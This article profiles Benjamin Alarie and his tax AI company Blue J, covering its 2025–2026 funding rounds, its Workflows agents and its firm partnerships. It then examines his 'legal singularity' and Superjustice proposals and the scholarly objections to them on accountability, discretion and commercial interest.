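In August 2025 Blue J announced that it had raised US$122 million from investors led by Oak HC/FT and Sapphire Ventures. The University of Toronto's *U of T startup Blue J Legal raises $167 million* cites a *Globe and Mail* report, based on securities filings, that the round valued the company at more than US$300 million.

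On November 10, 2026, the company announced a US$176 million round with a new lead investor, JMI Equity, at a valuation above US$700 million. It is separate from the 2025 round, which raised C$167 million. Alarie told Riehl (2026), in *AI tax research platform Blue J raises $176-million USD Series E*, that some of the money went to existing shareholders selling their shares, so the company has less than US$176 million from the round to spend. He did not disclose how much went to shareholders.

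Most of the new money is for Workflows, a set of AI agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They check tax returns before filing, draft replies to IRS letters, review partnership and trust agreements, and work out in which states a business owes tax. According to *Blue J raises $176M to put AI agents to work* (Stanciuc, 2026), each result comes with its sources and a record of the steps taken, so that a professional can check it. Alarie wants Workflows to handle almost any routine tax work by the end of 2027. Using agents for this work makes mistakes more serious, because an error that would once have stayed in a research answer could now end up in a letter to the tax authority.

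Three of the world's four largest accounting firms used Blue J by spring 2026, U of T Magazine reports. The Canada Revenue Agency uses it too. In October 2026 Blue J agreed to supply tax research to Legora, a Swedish legal AI platform. A deal with Deloitte Canada followed on November 19. Balakrishnan (2026) reports in *AI tax firm Blue J partners with Deloitte* that the deal gives the firm's 150 internal AI tools access to Blue J's tax library and lets Blue J tailor its answers to Deloitte's standards. Deloitte's technology chief for tax said the firm increasingly turns down even great products if they don't connect to its existing systems.

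### What Alarie would leave to people

Alarie told U of T Magazine that machines should do the research, synthesis and initial analysis, because "humans are slow and inconsistent at it". He thinks people should keep the final judgment, the advice to the client, and the ethical and strategic side of a tax position. He also thinks the professional's job has already changed from finding the answer to evaluating it. He compares Blue J to a riding mower for a landscaper who had been cutting grass with scissors.

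Alarie told VentureBeat that 15 hours of research now takes 15 seconds, but the measured savings are more modest. OpenAI reports that users save an average of 2.7 hours a week, which is valuable but well short of replacing an employee.

On a CPA Canada podcast, Alarie said that professionals who feel nervous about AI are right to notice the feeling, but he called the technology a boon. The decline in the number of American accountants gives his view some support. The United States has 340,000 fewer than it did five years ago, according to VentureBeat, and many of those who remain are close to retirement. If firms cannot fill their posts, software can do part of the work without putting anyone out of a job.

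Junior posts are a different matter, because research is a large part of what junior staff do. Balakrishnan (2026) reports in *Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop* that some big accounting firms are hesitating to hire while they invest in AI. A reader of the U of T Magazine profile commented that the software would mean fewer junior lawyers and accountants and fewer openings for students. But one accountant Balakrishnan interviewed thought AI could free juniors for more meaningful work.

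Alarie's division of labour also depends on a supply of people who can judge an answer. In a survey of 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers described in the same article, only 7 per cent had never come across a mistake from a public AI tool. Alarie replied that such errors are less likely when professionals use the technology, because they know how the rules vary by country, province and year. He also says Blue J becomes more useful as the user's expertise grows. But tax professionals have traditionally built much of that expertise by doing the research he wants to automate. Lau worries that less experienced staff will accept a wrong answer that sounds confident.

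Blue J's response so far is aimed at universities. It was already offering academics free licences in April 2026, and in July it announced free access for full-time faculty in the United States, Canada and Britain, promising that students would develop "lasting research judgment" instead of memorizing rules that may soon change (O'Bannon, 2026, *Blue J Offers Tax and Accounting Teachers and Students Free Access*). It is not yet known whether students learn as much from checking a machine's answers as earlier students did from finding their own.

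## Alarie's case for legal prediction and the objections to it

In 2016 Alarie argued that software would make court rulings easy to foresee. By 2026 he was proposing to rebuild the legal system around AI. His later claims build on the earlier ones but are harder to test.

### From Holmes to the 2016 essay

In an 1897 lecture called *The Path of the Law*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He reasoned that courts can call on the force of the state, and people pay lawyers to tell them when it is likely to be used against them.

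Alarie connected this idea with AI while he was associate dean, according to the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, a 2023 report on his work. Geoffrey Hinton was developing deep learning in the university's computer science department, and computing was getting cheaper every year. Alarie reasoned that if law is about prediction, and machine learning keeps getting better at prediction, law schools should prepare for it.

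Holmes's definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do suits an adviser better than a judge. A lawyer can tell a client how the Tax Court will probably rule, but the judge hearing the case needs reasons for her decision and cannot reach it by predicting what she will decide. Several of Alarie's critics start from this difference.

Alarie borrowed Holmes's title for his 2016 essay, "The Path of the Law: Towards Legal Singularity". Its two premises are that people will measure far more of the world over this century ("more data") and that computers will get better at finding patterns in the measurements ("better inference"). Deakin and Markou (2020) quote both premises in full in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*. Alarie concluded that these trends would end in a "legal singularity", and that the "naysayers" would be right until the evidence inevitably proved them wrong. He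 did not think this required human-level general AI, but he expected a legal system "beyond the complete understanding of any person".

Alarie predicted that tax law would move from standards, which courts apply after the event, to detailed rules that people can query beforehand. Today a delivery company and its courier sign a contract and may learn from a judge years later that the courier was an employee all along. Under Alarie's system they would enter the facts and get the answer before signing. The rule might have thousands of conditions, but nobody would have to read them, because software would apply them. Lawmakers would have less need to choose between a vague standard and a clear rule that misclassifies people.

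The two premises are easy to accept, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Better prediction reduces legal uncertainty but may not bring it close to zero. Some uncertainty comes from disagreement about what the law ought to be, which more data may not resolve. The remark about naysayers also makes the forecast very hard to refute, since any failure can be explained by saying that the singularity hasn't arrived yet.

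### Tax avoidance and functional completeness

Alarie next applied the idea to tax avoidance in a 2020 article, *Ahead by a Century*. The tax scholar Tim Edgar had argued that governments can and should eliminate avoidance through effective anti-avoidance rules. Alarie agreed with the aim but thought it too early to insist on strict measures, because the law is still incomplete and often does not specify in advance how it applies. A strict rule would presumably catch some people who could not have known that it applied to them. Alarie argued that over the coming decades, better methods of making law would fill these gaps and leave "effectively no further scope for tax avoidance".

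This seems optimistic, because taxpayers' advisers would have powerful software too and could use it to search a detailed tax code for gaps. In a *Tax Notes* article, Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023) acknowledge that publishing laws in advance gives advisers a chance to exploit ambiguities in them. For the law to become more complete, gaps would have to be closed faster than advisers found them.

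Alarie makes the argument most fully in *The Legal Singularity* (2023), which he wrote with Abdi Aidid, a Toronto law professor who had joined Blue J in 2018 and served as its vice-president of research. Their central idea is functional completeness, a state in which "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution". The law would balance competing policy goals sensibly, apply consistently to particular situations, and be administered with few mistakes. It would not be final, and people would still campaign to change it.

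Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 4)*, a blog post about the book, gives "universal legal literacy" as the other condition besides completeness, meaning that everyone would be able to understand their own rights and obligations. At present, clients often cannot tell whether they needed a lawyer's service or whether it was any good, so they have little influence over the price. Aidid and Alarie think AI could reduce this dependence on lawyers.

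They describe two new kinds of rule:

- A dynamic rule changes with conditions. If a government wants to halve greenhouse gas emissions in ten years, the threshold for a tax credit could move each year to keep the country on course.
- A microdirective is tailored to the individual case. The same tax credit could require deeper cuts from a large company than from a small one.

The microdirective comes from work by the legal scholar Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, one of Blue J's founders.

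By using the word "just", the book goes well beyond Holmes, because a model that predicted every ruling correctly would also predict the unjust ones. Aidid and Alarie therefore need the law to be well designed as well as predictable. Designing it well is partly a political matter, because someone has to decide how much more to ask of large companies. Alarie and colleagues would have human regulators check that rules proposed by AI match the government's objectives.

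### From predicting courts to redesigning legal institutions

Alarie developed the next stage with Samuel Becher, a law professor who works on contracts and consumer protection. In *LexOptima* (2025) they propose a legal system that would generate law in real time, taking account of each person's circumstances. Communities would help supply and manage the data and algorithms. They also list obstacles, including privacy, opaque algorithms, resistance from those who benefit from the current system, and the need for "robust human oversight".

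A second article, "Legal Order in the Age of AI Agents", deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Becher and Alarie argue that agents could spread legal knowledge and warn people of legal risks before any harm occurs. They also describe "algorithmic constitutionalism", in which AI systems incorporate constitutional norms and courts are no longer alone in enforcing them. They conclude that whether any of this serves the public depends on how people design the agents.

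Their book *Superjustice* came out in July 2026. Oxford University Press' website for the book, *Superjustice* (2026), describes personalised law, governance shared with local communities, and justice as a service available to everyone. The authors call their framework CRISPR-J, for "Cost-effective, Rapid, Inclusive, Smart, Predictive, Resilient Justice". Alarie writes on his own website that the first book argues that law is becoming computable, and the second describes what should replace institutions built around "scarcity, delay, and inconsistency".

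This is a different kind of claim from his earlier ones. Alarie's predictions of court decisions could be checked against the actual rulings, and his prediction in the Aspro case turned out to be wrong. In a redesigned legal system where software both generates a rule and applies it, there may be no independent ruling to compare the result with. People would then have to judge the system in other ways, such as by whether those who lose under it accept the outcome as fair.

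It also makes accountability more pressing. AEI's podcast about the new book, *Data-Driven Decisions in the Courtroom (with Benjamin Alarie)*, raises the question of who is responsible when an AI system contributes to a wrong legal decision. Alarie's answer in print has mostly been to keep people involved. In the 2023 article, judges compare the algorithm's decision with their own reasoning and look into any discrepancy. He told the University of Toronto that the technology should give judges more information "to better exercise their discretion".

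But *The Legal Singularity* also contemplates a much more radical change. In *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, a review of the book, Alschner (2023) reports that Aidid and Alarie speculate about replacing today's judiciary with a network of human and automated decision-makers, some with no human involvement, that would hand down millions of decisions. A judge can check an algorithm against her own reasoning only if she has time to work through the case herself. With millions of decisions, people could review a sample at most, and someone would still have to be accountable for the rest.

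### His views on AI progress and risk

Alarie has been confident about the direction of AI for a decade but vague about its speed. His timeframe was "this century" in 2016 and "the next decades" in 2020. In January 2022 he and Xue Griffin wrote that AI approaching human-level intelligence was "likely to be decades away" (reproduced in TaxProf Blog, 2022), but a year later he was rebuilding his company around language models.

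By August 2023 Alarie and colleagues were describing recent progress as "explosive". They thought generative AI could at least simulate an understanding of complex legal frameworks and would be critical to reaching the legal singularity, but they wrote that "we are not yet on the cusp" of it. That year Alarie also described the singularity as an ongoing process of improvement more than a destination, and warned that the way there could be "a bumpy ride".

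Alarie does not appear to have published a newer estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. His most specific recent forecast is a commercial goal for Blue J's agents to handle almost any routine tax work by the end of 2027. His other statements in 2026 are mostly about what legal institutions should do with AI that already exists or seems close.

Alarie mainly discusses the risks of unfair or badly governed systems. The 2016 essay did not deal with ethics, but the 2023 book has a chapter on it. Aidid and Alarie distinguish social problems that AI reproduces from problems that the technology itself creates. The *Tax Notes* article gives an example of the first kind, a study that found Black taxpayers were at least 2.9 times as likely as others to face an IRS audit. An algorithm trained on those audits could continue the disparity or make it worse. Aidid and Alarie oppose correcting the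 training data by hand, because nobody knows how large the correction should be and the altered data could no longer be used to test the model reliably. They would rather give the model more information about the social context.

"AI safety" is a key focus of the book, according to the same article. AI researchers often use the term when discussing the danger that a powerful system will pursue goals its makers did not intend, known as the alignment problem. Aidid and Alarie apply this idea to the law itself, which they think can drift away from society's needs and values. Loss of control over advanced AI is not prominent among the risks Alarie raises.

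### Objections and replies

Robert Weber, a law professor at Georgia State University, accepts for the sake of argument that the technology will work. In *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, Weber (2020) distinguishes two reasons for wanting predictable law. The first, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, is that it lets people plan. The second, which he traces to John Locke, is that a government cannot easily act arbitrarily if it has to state intelligible rules and justify them. An inscrutable program that always gave the right answer would be ideal for planning, but it would not give citizens any reasoning they could challenge. Weber also worries that a system which treats people as collections of data points would weaken the idea that the law applies to everyone as members of one community.

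Aidid and Alarie answer him in chapter 5 of their book. They argue that the predictability he wants to protect hardly exists, since citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to say what the law is. They add that the law already treats people differently, for example by imposing tax penalties more readily on experienced businesspeople. Both are good points, but the first answers only the part of the objection that concerns planning. On the second, a businesswoman who pays a penalty because of her experience knows the reason and can dispute it. She could dispute a microdirective in the same way only if the system could explain why it treated her differently.

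Simon Deakin of Cambridge and Christopher Markou, now at Nottingham, object that a model trained on past rulings captures only part of legal reasoning. Judges correct errors by looking back at earlier cases, and machine learning does something similar. But law adapts because judges also stretch old concepts to fit new situations and sometimes break with a precedent while applying it. In *Ex Machina Lex*, Markou and Deakin (2019) call a functionally complete legal system "a mirage". They illustrate their objection with the classification of work relationships, the subject of Blue J's first model.

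Suppose a higher court adopts a new test for couriers who find work through an app. A lawyer would see at once that dozens of older decisions no longer matter. But if the ruling is added to the data for a model trained on 361 worker cases, it counts as only one more case unless someone removes the old ones or gives them less weight.

Aidid and Alarie reply that software works from the "same building blocks" as lawyers do, because it too starts from settled law and settled facts. They also accuse such critics of defending complexity at the expense of litigants. If legal reasoning is a form of experimentation, as Deakin and Markou have described it, then the experiments are on somebody's "life, liberty or property". Alarie and colleagues add an example from tax law, where a person can sometimes escape liability for a joint tax debt if holding them to it would be "inequitable". Models can identify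 the factors that drive these decisions even though the standard is vague. This shows patterns in how judges apply the standard, but not that a model can tell when those patterns should change.

The objection is weaker against language models than it was against the older software, because language models can draft an argument for departing from a precedent, and Blue J can add a new ruling to its library without retraining anything. But an argument changes the law only if someone with authority accepts it, and a system that settled most questions before they reached a court would give judges fewer chances to accept new arguments.

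Wolfgang Alschner, who holds a law chair at the University of Ottawa and is cross-appointed in computer science, is much friendlier. He found the case for the legal singularity compelling but its main ideas "strangely underspecified". He distinguishes "soft" predictability, a good guess about what a court will do, from "hard" predictability, which is certainty. The singularity is supposed to bring certainty, but machine learning produces probabilities. He thinks the book neglects law written as computer code, which could provide certainty in areas that suit it. He also points out that several of the book's best examples, such as speed limits that change with traffic, depend on predicting the physical world, where data is far more plentiful than in law. He was surprised that a book published in 2023 had so little about language models.

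The book preceded his review, so it contains no direct reply. Its definition of completeness as adequate coverage makes completeness easier to achieve, and the *Tax Notes* article had already given generative AI a larger role, but neither turns a probability into a certainty. A microdirective could provide certainty because it would be the law itself, not a forecast of a judge's decision. This may help explain why Alarie moved on from predicting courts to designing institutions.

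*Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou 2026), a working paper from June, makes the objection that is hardest for Alarie to answer. It argues that automation keeps discretion in the law but moves it into the choice of data, the features a model considers, the thresholds that trigger a decision and the handling of exceptions. Courts are used to reviewing a judge's reasons, but they have no easy way to review these choices. For Blue J's partnership model, for example, the staff chose which decisions to leave out and which facts to code. Such choices matter little when the model is used for advice, but they would matter a great deal if it decided who owed tax.

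Markou says the replies in chapter 5 do not address this argument. Aidid and Alarie divide their critics into those who think legal reasoning has some quality computers cannot capture and those who defend the principles of the rule of law. Markou belongs to neither group, and his objection would apply even to an accurate and transparent system. He is right that the "same building blocks" reply does not help here, because it does not settle who selects the facts and on what terms. *LexOptima*, with its community-run data and algorithms, might be the start of an answer if the people affected could challenge the choices as well as contribute to them.

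Markou's larger conclusion, that the result would be "no longer law", is less secure because it depends on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory that law sustains itself through continuing argument, decision and revision. On this view, the delays of legal procedure are part of what makes it law. Someone who has waited three years for a hearing may not care whether a quicker system counts as law, and Markou concedes that the merits of such a substitute are open to debate.

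### Commercial interest

Alarie argues for wider use of the kind of tool he sells, and he is open about this. His *Tax Notes* articles and the *Superjustice* website identify him as Blue J's chief executive. On his own site, he describes the company as a "commercialization" of his academic research.

The scholarship and the marketing sometimes overlap, though. The 2023 *Tax Notes* article on the legal singularity has a footnote promoting Ask Blue J, the company's new language-model product. Blue J promoted the book in a series of blog posts, one of which calls the same product "a step towards legal completeness". Aidid was still working with the company as an innovation specialist while the book was being prepared.

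His critics mostly treat this as part of a wider pattern. Deakin and Markou introduce Alarie as a "legal scholar and LegalTech entrepreneur" in a chapter where they complain about investment-fuelled promises from legal software companies. Markou refers to the "commercial ecosystem" around the idea. He agrees that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but he expects the remedy to worsen the inequality, because the public has even less say over software contracts and vendor relationships than over courts.

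Alarie's commercial interest in legal prediction does not refute his argument, but it matters more in weighing his evidence. Aidid and Alarie's main evidence that legal prediction is feasible is their own model of the economic substance doctrine, which has an accuracy above 90 per cent. An independent replication would be more convincing.

Universal legal literacy is also in some tension with Blue J's business. Alarie and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that generative AI could entrench inequality if crucial legal information stays behind paywalls, and hope cheap computing will solve the problem. But Blue J's advantage over ChatGPT comes partly from licensed commentary that the public has to pay to read, and cheaper computing would not make that commentary free.
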